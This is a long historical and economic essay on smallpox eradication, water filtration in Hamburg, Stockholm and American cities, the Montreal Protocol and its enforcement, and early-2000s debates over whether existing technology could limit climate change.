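For most of the nineteenth century, vaccinators maintained the vaccine by passing it from one person's arm to the next. This chain of transfers could break, and it sometimes spread syphilis. Immunity also faded, so people needed vaccinating again. Growing the vaccine on calves solved the supply problem. By about 1950, Europe, North America and the Soviet Union had largely eliminated smallpox using liquid vaccine and health services that could reach most people.

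Liquid vaccine spoiled within days in tropical heat. In the early 1950s, Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute in London worked out how to mass-produce a freeze-dried vaccine that stayed potent for a month or more at 37 °C. Hot countries therefore had no technique that was adequate in scale and price until more than 150 years after Jenner's experiment. This explains most of the delay, but not the last 25 years of it.

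In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide, and WHO's member states adopted the goal the next year. According to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*, the disease was then endemic in 59 countries with about 60 per cent of the world's population. WHO left the work and most of the cost to national governments, relied on donated vaccine and gave priority to malaria. It also did not know how much smallpox there was. Countries reported 77,555 cases in 1959, but the Center for Global Development notes that as few as one case in a hundred may have been recorded. Several countries, including China, which was not then a WHO member, were nevertheless close to stopping transmission on their own.

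### What the programme of 1967 added

In 1966 WHO's members voted special funds for an intensified programme, which began on 1 January 1967 with a target of ten years. The programme relied on freeze-dried vaccine, which was no longer new but often of poor quality. Tests in 1967 suggested that no more than a tenth of the vaccine in use in endemic countries met international standards. WHO arranged for laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands to test batches, and helped manufacturers to improve.

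The bifurcated needle was newer. Benjamin Rubin, of the American firm Wyeth, had invented it in the 1960s. It has two small prongs that hold a drop of vaccine between them, and the vaccinator pricks the skin about fifteen times in one spot. The needle used about a quarter as much vaccine as older methods, and a villager with no medical training could learn to use it in minutes.

The other addition was a new way of choosing whom to vaccinate. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine for the whole population. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, then vaccinated the people around each one. The outbreak stopped although most of the region remained unvaccinated. This worked because smallpox spreads fairly slowly, usually through close contact, and because vaccination can still protect someone a few days after exposure. The programme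 adopted the method widely and called it "surveillance and containment".

| Year | Reported cases | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 132,000 | The intensified programme begins |
| 1968 | 80,000 | The bifurcated needle comes into use |
| 1969 | 54,000 | |
| 1970 | 34,000 | Last case in West Africa |
| 1971 | 53,000 | Last case in Brazil |
| 1972 | 65,000 | Last case in Indonesia; the disease returns to Bangladesh |
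| 1973 | 136,000 | India begins large house-to-house searches |
| 1974 | 218,000 | A severe epidemic in India |
| 1975 | 19,000 | Last cases in India and Bangladesh |
| 1976 | under 1,000 | Last case in Ethiopia |
| 1977 | 3,200 | Last natural case, in Somalia |
| 1978 | 2 | An outbreak from a laboratory in Birmingham, England |

The table covers only reported cases. *Smallpox and its eradication* (Fenner 1988), the official WHO history, gives about 132,000 for 1967, while the abstract of a 1977 paper, *Smallpox eradication*, estimates that 10 to 15 million people caught the disease that year. The rise up to 1974 came partly from a real epidemic and partly from better searching, so the true number may have been falling for some of that time. Searchers missed many cases even late in the campaign. The 1977 paper counts only two known active cases in December 1976, but Somalia reported more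 than 3,000 the following year.

Historians should also treat the official account with some care. Donald Henderson and Isao Arita, who each ran WHO's smallpox unit, helped write it, and it covers the years after 1967 much more fully than the earlier national campaigns.

### Soviet vaccine and American money

The United States and the Soviet Union contributed separately to the WHO programme. The Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine over two decades, much of it to India. The US Centers for Disease Control worked in twenty countries of West and Central Africa, where it combined smallpox and measles vaccination. Those countries could afford to continue smallpox vaccination because a dose cost only a cent or two, whereas measles vaccine cost $1.75. Henderson, an American, headed the unit in Geneva, and Soviet doctors worked in it.

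Both governments had selfish reasons to help. Travellers kept bringing smallpox into the Soviet Union from neighbouring countries. The United States had not had an outbreak since 1949 but still spent about $150 million a year on routine vaccination and border checks. The two countries remained military rivals, and the Soviet Union was secretly developing the virus as a weapon.

The programme cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1979, and the endemic countries paid about two-thirds of that. Two years of American precautions cost about as much as the whole campaign, yet donors were slow to give. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the official history, lists $2.4 million from WHO's regular budget in 1967, alongside voluntary gifts and direct aid between governments. In constant dollars, WHO's own spending seldom exceeded that sum in later years. Vaccine was always short,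 and appeals for a few million dollars more never got an adequate response. Each government could hope that another would pay, the same kind of problem that Hardin described among herdsmen.

The freeze-dried vaccine and the needle were techniques. The testing laboratories, the case reports and the WHO unit were institutions, though the laboratories also needed techniques. Surveillance and containment is harder to classify. Knowing whom to vaccinate is practical knowledge, and it was not entirely new, since the English town of Leicester had controlled smallpox in the late nineteenth century by finding cases and isolating their contacts. But the method is useless unless people report cases and responders have the authority and transport to act.

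India's campaign is the closest there is to a test of smallpox vaccination without an organisation to find cases. The national campaign began in 1962 and used freeze-dried vaccine. By the official count, it gave hundreds of millions of vaccinations, but epidemics continued. In 1973 India began sending health workers from house to house to look for cases, and it recorded its last case in May 1975. The comparison is imperfect because a better needle had also been introduced in between. Still, it suggests that by the 1970s India mainly lacked the organisation to find cases, though the searchers would have had little to offer without a vaccine that survived the heat.

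### Hamburg and Altona

Filtered water is a less complete fix than vaccination because it blocks only one route by which people catch certain diseases. The classic evidence for filtration comes from the Hamburg cholera epidemic of 1892. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Cholera Epidemic in Hamburg (1892)*, the epidemic lasted ten weeks, stopped the port's trade, and killed more than half of those infected.

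Hamburg, Altona and Wandsbek (then spelled Wandsbeck) were separate towns that had grown into one another. Hamburg took water from the river Elbe above the city and did not filter it. Altona took its water below the city, after the river had received the waste of nearly 800,000 people, but passed it through sand. Wandsbek filtered water from a fairly clean lake. An early twentieth-century book, *History of Sanitation*, gives the results:

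| Town | Population | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 640,000 | 8,605 | 134.4 |
| Altona | 143,000 | 328 | 23.0 |
| Wandsbek | 20,000 | 43 | 22.0 |

At Altona's rate, about 7,100 fewer people would have died in Hamburg. The bacteriologist Robert Koch thought these figures understated the difference, since many of Altona's victims had caught the disease in Hamburg. The best evidence comes from the boundary between the two cities. *Professor Koch on the Bacteriological Diagnosis of Cholera, Water-Filtration and Cholera* describes a street where the Hamburg side had cholera and the Altona side did not. A crowded block called the Hamburger Platz belonged to Hamburg but got its water from Altona, and it had no cholera, although people died in the Hamburg houses around it. The soil, the sewers and the kind of tenant were the same on both sides of the boundary.

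Koch was arguing against Max von Pettenkofer, who held that cholera depended on the soil and that dirty water only helped make the soil suitable for it. Koch's account is therefore partisan, but the boundary is hard to explain any other way. He also noticed that his opponents would now have to recommend filters too, whatever they thought caused cholera.

Sand filters need competent staff and somebody to check their work. Dirt from the river settles on the sand, and this film of mud does most of the filtering. It takes eight to ten hours to form in a river rich in clay and at least a day in some other waters. According to Koch, the water must pass through no faster than about 100 millimetres an hour, and the sand must stay at least 30 centimetres deep. When the film clogs, workers have to scrape it off and let a new one form before anyone drinks the water. Customers can't tell if this is done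 badly, because the water still looks clear. Koch had inspected many waterworks and found few as careful as Altona's. Even Altona had a small outbreak the next winter, after frost disrupted one of its filters.

Knutsson (2025), in *The effect of water filtration on cholera mortality*, matched Stockholm's water contracts to individual deaths, address by address, for the cholera epidemic of 1866, when about 26 per cent of residents had filtered water at home. Death rates rose far less during the outbreak at addresses with filtered water than at those without it, and he concludes that filtered water could remove almost all the risk of dying from cholera. Richer households may have signed up first, which could distort the comparison, but different classes often shared a building, and he could check whether the addresses had differed before the epidemic.

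Stockholm had wanted pressurised water partly for factories, firefighting and street cleaning, and had not built its waterworks to stop cholera. A pamphlet that the city's physicians handed out in 1866 advised people to keep their feet warm and drink less liquor, but did not mention drinking water. Evidently, a technique can spread before people understand its main benefit if they want it for something else.

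### Filters, chlorine and American death rates

Chlorination kills bacteria that a filter lets through. In 1908 Jersey City became the first American city to chlorinate its water supply. It used bleaching powder, which the soda-makers of St Helens had once made from their unwanted acid. Workers mixed the powder with water to make a paste and added it at 8 to 16 pounds per million gallons.

In 2005 two American economists, Cutler and Miller, published the most influential estimate of what these techniques achieved, which they corrected in a later *Erratum*. They studied 13 large cities between 1900 and 1936 and made use of the different years in which the cities had built their works. If filters save lives, each city's death rate should drop when its filters open, compared with cities that do not yet have them. Their regression controlled for permanent differences between cities, events that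 affected every city in the same year, and each city's long-term trend.

Filtration and chlorination together changed the natural logarithm of the death rate by −0.13, which is a fall of about 12 per cent. Total mortality in the cities fell by 30 per cent over the period, so the share due to clean water was:

(1 − e^−0.13) / 0.30 ≈ 0.41

The original article's figure of 43 per cent came from dividing 0.13 by 0.30. The correction changed the share for infant deaths more, from 74 to 59 per cent.

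Anderson, Charles and Rees (2018), in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found a much smaller effect. A filtration plant cut typhoid deaths by nearly 40 per cent and infant deaths by 11 to 13 per cent. But it reduced total mortality by only 1 to 3 per cent, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. Chlorination, sewage treatment and rules on clean milk had no clear effect.

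Some of the gap came from data errors. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019), in a reply of the same title, report that 79 of the 410 infant death counts in the earlier study were wrong. Correcting them cut the estimated effect of filters on infant mortality from −43 to −13 log points (hundredths on the logarithmic scale). Cutler and Miller accepted this correction.

The dispute over total mortality is about how to estimate each city's population. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used death rates that the Census Bureau had published at the time, which assumed that cities were still growing as they had in the previous decade. Detroit was growing much faster. The Bureau's method put its 1917 population at just over 600,000, while a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives more than 800,000. Underestimating the population inflated Detroit's death rate to 1,894 per 100,000, instead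 of 1,405. Using the straight-line method throughout roughly halves the estimated effect of filters.

The two teams also chose different years for Philadelphia's change to filtered water. The city opened its filter plants one by one between 1902 and 1909. In their reply, *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"* (2020), Cutler and Miller tried all 8,192 combinations of the two teams' dates, and every result fell within the margin of error of their original estimate. They still credit filtration with 38 per cent of the fall in total mortality. Anderson and colleagues get only 8 to 14 per cent after changing the statistical model, the dates and the population figures and adding the other cities.

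Anderson and colleagues seem to be right about the population figures, at least for cities like Detroit. The causes of death give another reason to doubt the high estimate. Typhoid nearly disappeared from the 13 cities, but by the figures in Cutler and Miller's *Erratum* this accounts for only about 8 per cent of the fall in total mortality. About 20 of their 41 percentage points come from pneumonia, tuberculosis, meningitis and diphtheria, which people do not usually catch from water. Dirty water may have weakened people who then died of something else, but the same pattern would appear if cities tended to build filters while other conditions were also improving.

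Clean water may have saved lives even if the lower estimate is right. In NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, a summary of their later work, Anderson, Charles and Rees report that chlorination cut Black infant mortality by 9 per cent but had no visible effect on white infants, possibly because Black families were less able to boil their water. Most of this research starts in 1900, after the worst of the cholera years, so it cannot settle how many lives filters saved in the nineteenth century.

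### Who paid for the waterworks

Neighboring Altona had been filtering its water since 1859, so an adequate technique was available to Hamburg for 33 years before its 1892 cholera epidemic. Hamburg's assembly, where property owners had great influence, spent years arguing over the cost of filters, and the filtration works were still unfinished when the epidemic began. The city opened them in May 1893, within a year of the outbreak.

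A city has to pay nearly all the cost of a waterworks before it delivers any water, so the city must borrow and voters must accept the debt. In the 1850s, Stockholm judged that building water and sewer systems together was too expensive, and it built the water system first. It could charge for tap water, and by 1870 households provided about 70 per cent of the revenue from water use. The economist Chapman notes that in Britain, local authorities accounted for over 41 per cent of all public spending by 1890, much of it on water and sewers. In the United States, city health experts used typhoid figures from places that filtered their water to persuade doubtful politicians that the investment was sound.

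The cost of each technique affected how fast it spread. All 25 cities that Anderson and colleagues studied were chlorinating by 1928, because chlorine was cheap. Only 17 had built filters by 1940, though some of the others needed them less because they piped in clean water from distant reservoirs. Despite chlorine's low cost, many smaller towns disliked its taste, and as late as 1939 only a third of American waterworks used it.

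Public ownership helped because a private company pays for the filters it installs, but much of the benefit goes to people it cannot charge. The public share of American waterworks rose from less than half in 1890 to about 70 per cent by the mid-1920s. But Hamburg's waterworks were public all along, and London's were private when an Act of 1852 ordered the companies to filter their water. One of those companies let unfiltered water into its mains in 1866, and cholera killed thousands of people in the district it served. Ownership seems to have mattered less than whether somebody could make the operator pay for filters and run them properly.

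Sewage treatment required more compulsion than clean drinking water did, because it mainly helps the towns downstream. Around Boston, the law made every municipality in the harbour's watershed join a common sewerage district and pay for it. Anderson and colleagues report that clean water and sewers together accounted for about a third of the fall in deaths among children under five across 60 Massachusetts municipalities between 1880 and 1920. Knutsson adds that neither measure worked there without the other.

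## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer is a harder test for institutions than city water because no authority can compel countries the way Massachusetts compelled the towns around Boston. The gases that damage the ozone layer spread through the whole atmosphere, so a country that gives them up protects everyone else as much as itself. Governments have nevertheless ended almost all use of these gases under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty adopted in September 1987. Some credit the treaty with this success, while others say industry agreed to it only because substitutes were ready.

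### What scientists knew in 1974, 1985 and 1987

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. A layer of it, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Chemists at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s to replace refrigerants that could catch fire or poison people. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, foams and air conditioners, and to clean electronics.

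CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to drift up to the ozone layer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that strong ultraviolet light would break them apart there and free their chlorine, which would then destroy ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound.

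Nobody had yet measured any loss, and forecasts varied widely. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual loss of about 16 per cent, but by 1984 it had cut its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent. Then in May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". It forms because icy clouds in the polar winter convert inert chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone when the sun returns.

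When diplomats met in Montreal, scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole. Research aircraft were flying into it from southern Chile that month, and the measurements that convinced most scientists came out only after the signing. Governments therefore acted on a strong theory and an alarming observation before they had proof that the theory explained the hole.

### Did substitutes exist in 1987?

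Substitutes for CFCs in spray cans had existed for years. Propane and butane worked as propellants and cost less, though they were flammable. Many American consumers stopped buying CFC sprays after 1974, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production of the two main CFCs was back to about its 1974 level.

Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, began looking for substitutes in the 1970s and identified several candidates, including HFC-134a, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), which contains no chlorine. HFC-134a would have cost several times as much as the CFC it replaced, and DuPont largely stopped the work around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 the company said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation created the demand. DuPont still had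 to test them for toxicity and build plants, and refrigerator makers needed new lubricating oils. The first commercial plants for HFC-134a opened at the end of 1990.

Electronics firms had no general replacement for CFC-113, the solvent they used to clean circuit boards. In January 1988, four months after the signing, the telephone company AT&T announced a cleaner made partly from citrus peel. Many firms later found that they did not need to clean the boards at all if they changed the solder.

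DuPont's behaviour also counts against the idea that industry wanted a ban because it had a replacement to sell. The American industry's lobby group accepted a limit on growth in September 1986, but in March 1988 DuPont's chairman still wrote to senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Within three weeks, after a NASA-led panel reported ozone losses over populated northern latitudes, the company said it would stop making CFCs. A large chemical firm could expect to do well selling costlier substitutes, but only if a rule created a market for them.

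In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2021), the economist Eugénie Dugoua compared patents and scientific articles on CFC substitutes with those on other hazardous chemicals that the treaty did not cover. She found that work on the substitutes rose sharply after 1987, which suggests that they were not ready when the treaty was signed that year, since firms would then have had much less left to invent.

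Firms already knew how to replace CFCs in spray cans. For refrigerators, chemists knew a suitable molecule, but nobody could yet supply it at the scale and price required. For much of electronics, nobody yet knew how to replace CFCs. Firms could meet the original target of halving CFC use with what they already knew, which probably made the protocol easier to sign. The complete phase-out that followed was closer to a rule that forces firms to develop new technology.

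### How the treaty worked

The 1987 text covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related gases used in fire extinguishers. Richer countries had to freeze their use of the CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20 per cent by mid-1994 and halve it by mid-1999. The limits applied to the total for all five CFCs, with each gas weighted by the damage it does to ozone, so a country could stop using CFCs in spray cans first and leave the more difficult uses until later. Poorer countries with low use could wait ten more years.

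Members meet every year, and the treaty's targets are easy to tighten. A large enough majority can speed up the cuts for a gas already on the list, and the decision binds every member without new ratification. Adding a gas to the list takes a formal amendment. In London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC use in richer countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen two years later they moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

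Members relied on expert panels to tell them how fast they could phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. The World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* describes three of these panels, which cover the science, the technology and its economics, and the environmental effects. Many of the technology experts worked for firms that used CFCs, so they had a conflict of interest, but they also knew which uses could change. In 1989 they reported that countries could cut CFC use by about 95 per cent by 2000, far more than the treaty then required. Edward Parson, in his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives these panels much of the credit for the pace of the phase-out, because firms solved problems in the course of assessing them.

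China and India stayed out at first, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the remedy. The London meeting therefore set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching in poorer countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

### Barrett on the incentive to join

The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell CFCs to them or buy refrigerators and air conditioners containing CFCs from them. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these limits changed each country's incentive from staying out to doing whatever most other countries do.

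Suppose there are 100 identical countries. A country that gives up CFCs pays 10, and every country, itself included, gains 1. If all of them give up CFCs, each is better off by 90. But any single country loses 9 by joining, whatever the others do, so it has the same incentive not to cooperate as the herders on Hardin's pasture.

Now suppose that a country gains 0.2 from each partner with which it trades CFCs and CFC products, and that members trade only with members. A country that joins loses its trade with non-members but keeps its trade with members.

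| Other countries already in | Gain from joining, without trade limits | Gain from joining, with trade limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | −28.8 |
| 50 | −9 | −8.8 |
| 72 | −9 | 0 |
| 90 | −9 | +7.2 |

When fewer than 50 other countries have joined, the trade limits make joining even less attractive than it would be without them. When 50 to 72 have joined, the limits make joining more attractive, but not enough for the next country to gain by it. Once 73 have joined, the next country gains by joining, and so does every country after it. A treaty like this therefore has to start large. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

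In this example, a better technique that cuts the cost of switching from 10 to 3 lowers the tipping point from 73 countries to 55. If the cost falls below 1, countries will switch without any treaty.

Real countries differed, and Barrett points out that the United States had good reason to act even if nobody else did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the 1987 cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States made the cuts alone, the benefits would still be about $1.4 trillion. The threat to restrict trade was also believable, because restrictions would cost members little and stop CFC factories from moving abroad. A climate treaty would have to threaten trade in far more goods.

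The effect of the trade restrictions is hard to separate from that of the fund, which arrived soon after them and gave poorer countries another reason to join. Taiwan helps separate the two because it got no money from the fund. It could not join the treaty, since it has no seat at the United Nations, but it cut CFCs on the treaty's schedule to avoid the trade restrictions.

### The state of the ozone layer

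Members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The atmosphere responds much more slowly, because CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the air and CFC-12 about 100. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

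The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. The executive summary of the next edition is out and the full report will follow at the end of 2026, according to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere.

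The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum loss of 36.7 million tons of ozone compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Weather was the main cause, as an unusually strong ring of polar winds kept the cold air together. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, says the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000 (The Pulse of NH's 2026 repost of the ABC News story).

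That comparison understates what the treaty has prevented, because chlorine would have kept rising after 2000 without it. In 2009 Newman and his colleagues modelled a world in which CFC production grew by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. The result depends on nobody acting even after the damage became obvious, which is hard to believe.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

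Countries report their own production to the treaty's secretariat, and by 2010 they were reporting almost no CFC-11. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the increase, so they concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again. Differences in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres, and other pollutants that arrived at a Hawaiian observatory in the same air, suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia.

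The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. They said it was cheaper and made better foam than the legal alternative. A year later Matthew Rigby and his colleagues narrowed down the source with measurements from one South Korean and one Japanese island. The instruments recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China, and the researchers used a computer model of the winds to trace these to their origin. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

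China inspected foam factories, closed illegal plants and tightened its controls. By 2019 annual global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes, and according to two papers published in *Nature* in 2021, the damage to the ozone layer would be small if emissions kept falling. The episode shows that the treaty still matters after substitutes become common, because some firms will go back to a banned gas when it saves them money and they expect nobody to notice.

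Atmospheric scientists detected the rise in CFC-11 emissions with networks built largely for research. This method works because the gas escapes into air that anyone can sample, so it would not help check compliance with an AI agreement. Even for CFC-11, scientists could trace only about half of the global rise, to eastern China. They could not locate the source of the rest because few stations were close enough to other likely sources. The protocol's members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on the arrangements.

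A legal exemption may now matter more than cheating. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks (raw materials for other chemicals). Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators assumed only 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use instead rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes. Reimann and colleagues expect this to delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. Even without the delay, their date would be about 2066, whereas WMO gives 2040 for most of the world, so the two evidently measure recovery differently.

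### Replacements that warm the climate

The first replacements for CFCs were often hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone but still contain chlorine. HFCs then replaced both. They don't deplete ozone, but a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide over a century. CFC-12 has several times the warming effect of HFC-134a, so the switch still reduced warming overall. But demand for cooling was growing fast, and HFCs would have cancelled part of that reduction.

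Some of this cost was avoidable. In 1993 a former East German firm, working with Greenpeace, began selling refrigerators that ran on propane and butane. These gases were cheap and unpatented, so chemical companies had little reason to promote them. They are flammable, but a household refrigerator needs only a very small amount, and many new refrigerators now use them.

Treaty members dealt with HFCs through the Kigali Amendment of 2016. It commits countries to cut HFC use by 80 per cent by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). It will also restrict HFC trade with non-members from 2033. The 2022 assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Almost all members have met their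 first targets so far. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, is not being controlled as planned. Factories can destroy it, but measurements of the air show higher emissions than countries report. In Kigali, members asked for more analysis and encouraged one another to share data voluntarily.

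The fund's budget is also shrinking. The treaty's technology panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). Members agreed on $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Nearly half of the $695 million is left over from earlier budgets.

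## Climate change: invent first or deploy what exists

Firms ended the use of CFCs by replacing one family of chemicals. Carbon dioxide emissions come mostly from coal, oil and gas, which supplied about 85 per cent of the world's energy at the start of this century. Cutting those emissions means rebuilding power stations, vehicles, heating systems and much of industry. Each country also has the same incentive as Hardin's herdsmen to leave the sacrifice to others, and the sacrifice is larger than it was for CFCs.

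In the early 2000s, two groups of scientists argued in the journal *Science* over whether the techniques needed to limit climate change already existed. One group wanted a huge research effort to find new energy sources, and the other wanted governments to deploy what was already available. We can now judge both positions against more than twenty years of figures.

### Hoffert's case for new energy sources

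Martin Hoffert, a physicist at New York University, and his colleagues published their paper in November 2002, beginning with how much power the world would need. Fossil fuels then supplied about 10 terawatts (trillion watts). In the abstract for a NASA Goddard talk on the subject, *Energy for a Greenhouse Planet*, Hoffert wrote that by mid-century the world could need several times as much power from sources that emit no carbon dioxide, even if it used energy more efficiently.

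The team then assessed candidates ranging from wind and nuclear power to satellites that would collect sunlight in space. According to MIT News' *Aggressive energy research needed to curb global warming*, they found that no existing energy source or combination of sources could adequately replace fossil fuels, and that regulation alone would not stabilise the climate. For example, the paper estimated that supplying 10 terawatts from solar power would take about 220,000 square kilometres of panels, while all the cells shipped between 1982 and 1998 would have covered about three square kilometres.

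This argument suited governments that did not want to limit emissions. Grist's *Climate Stability Possible with Current Technology, Researchers Say* quotes the American energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, calling for "revolutionary technologies" after his government had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases. This helps explain why the reply was so blunt, though it doesn't make Hoffert wrong.

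### Pacala and Socolow's wedges

In August 2004, the Princeton ecologist Stephen Pacala and the Princeton engineer Robert Socolow claimed in *Stabilization Wedges* that people could solve the climate problem for fifty years "simply by scaling up what we already know how to do".

Pacala and Socolow measured emissions in tons of carbon, each of which makes about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide. The world was emitting about 7 billion tons of carbon a year. If emissions kept growing at 1.5 per cent a year, they would double to about 14 billion tons by 2054. Pacala and Socolow wanted to hold them at 7 billion, as a first step towards keeping carbon dioxide in the air below about 500 parts per million. The level before industrialisation was 280.

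On a graph, the gap between the rising line and the flat one is a triangle, 50 years long and 7 billion tons high at the end:

½ × 50 years × 7 billion tons a year = 175 billion tons

They cut the triangle into seven "wedges". Each wedge is an activity whose savings grow steadily from zero in 2004 to 1 billion tons a year in 2054, adding up to 25 billion tons over the fifty years.

They then listed 15 ways to fill a wedge. Two billion cars could average 60 miles per gallon instead of 30, or drive half as far. Power companies could triple the world's nuclear capacity, using the new reactors in place of coal plants. Engineers could capture carbon dioxide at power stations and bury it at 3,500 sites, each the size of Norway's Sleipner project under the North Sea. Governments could end tropical deforestation and plant new forests. Every option was already in use somewhere at an industrial scale,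 and the world needed only about half of them.

In *Stabilization Wedges*, a talk at the UN climate negotiations in December 2004, Socolow (2004) told governments that the world's lack of technological readiness was no excuse for inaction. But the original paper also said that emissions would eventually have to fall to zero, that the second half of the century would need revolutionary techniques, and that research on them had to begin at once. It left out costs, except to say that filling a wedge would generally require some price on carbon.

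The two papers were therefore partly answering different questions. Pacala and Socolow asked whether engineers had built a technology and shown that it worked, while Hoffert also asked whether it could supply most of the world's energy. Neither test shows whether people would pay for it. Solar panels were on sale in 2004, but solar power was not adequate by that third test.

### Nineteen wedges, or thirty-one

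The number seven depended heavily on the forecast. Pacala and Socolow calculated that the world would need about ten wedges if emissions grew by 2 per cent a year, and about 18 if they grew by 3 per cent. Their forecast also assumed that, even without climate policy, the world economy would keep becoming more efficient and moving to cleaner fuels at the usual pace.

In 2013 a group that included Hoffert recounted the wedges. Emissions had grown faster than expected, so just holding them at their 2010 level for fifty years would take nine wedges. Nine wedges would still not be enough, because in the group's climate model flat emissions pushed carbon dioxide past 500 parts per million by 2049 and warmed the world by about 1.9°C by 2060. The exact dates are somewhat uncertain, since that model predicted more carbon dioxide than other models because its simulated Amazon rainforest tended to die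 back.

The larger disagreement was over what it means to solve the problem. Warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have emitted, so it continues even if annual emissions stay flat. The group therefore added ten wedges to cut emissions to zero over the fifty years, for a total of 19. Another 12 "hidden" wedges represented the ordinary progress that forecasts assume. If that progress stopped, 31 wedges would be needed.

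"Rethinking Wedges" concluded that current techniques could not supply enough clean energy soon enough or cheaply enough. But the need for more wedges of emissions cuts does not show that they must come from new inventions. The need also grows when the world deploys existing technology too slowly, which was Pacala and Socolow's complaint.

### Carbon prices, research and subsidies

Most environmental groups wanted to put a price on carbon through a tax or permits that firms could trade. A small American think tank, the Breakthrough Institute, argued instead for large public investments in clean energy. According to its Breakthrough Journal, few others shared this position in the 2000s, when environmental foundations were putting $100 million into a campaign for tradable permits.

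The economist Jeffrey Sachs made a similar case in 2008, in Scientific American's *Keys to Climate Protection (Extended version)*. He thought Europe's permit market might shift a few decisions from coal to gas, but would not lead anyone to develop a new energy system. He argued that new technologies also needed research, public money for the first plants, which would be expensive, new power lines or pipelines, and suitable rules. A failure in any one of these could prevent a technology from being adopted.

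A rough calculation shows why he was right about the price. A coal plant emits about a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of electricity, so a carbon price of $20 a ton adds about 2 cents. In 2010 electricity from large new solar plants cost over 40 cents on average, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). If coal power cost 6 cents, solar could have competed only with a carbon price of about $340 a ton, which no government was going to charge. A subsidy could cover the same gap for a small amount of solar power and cost far less in total.

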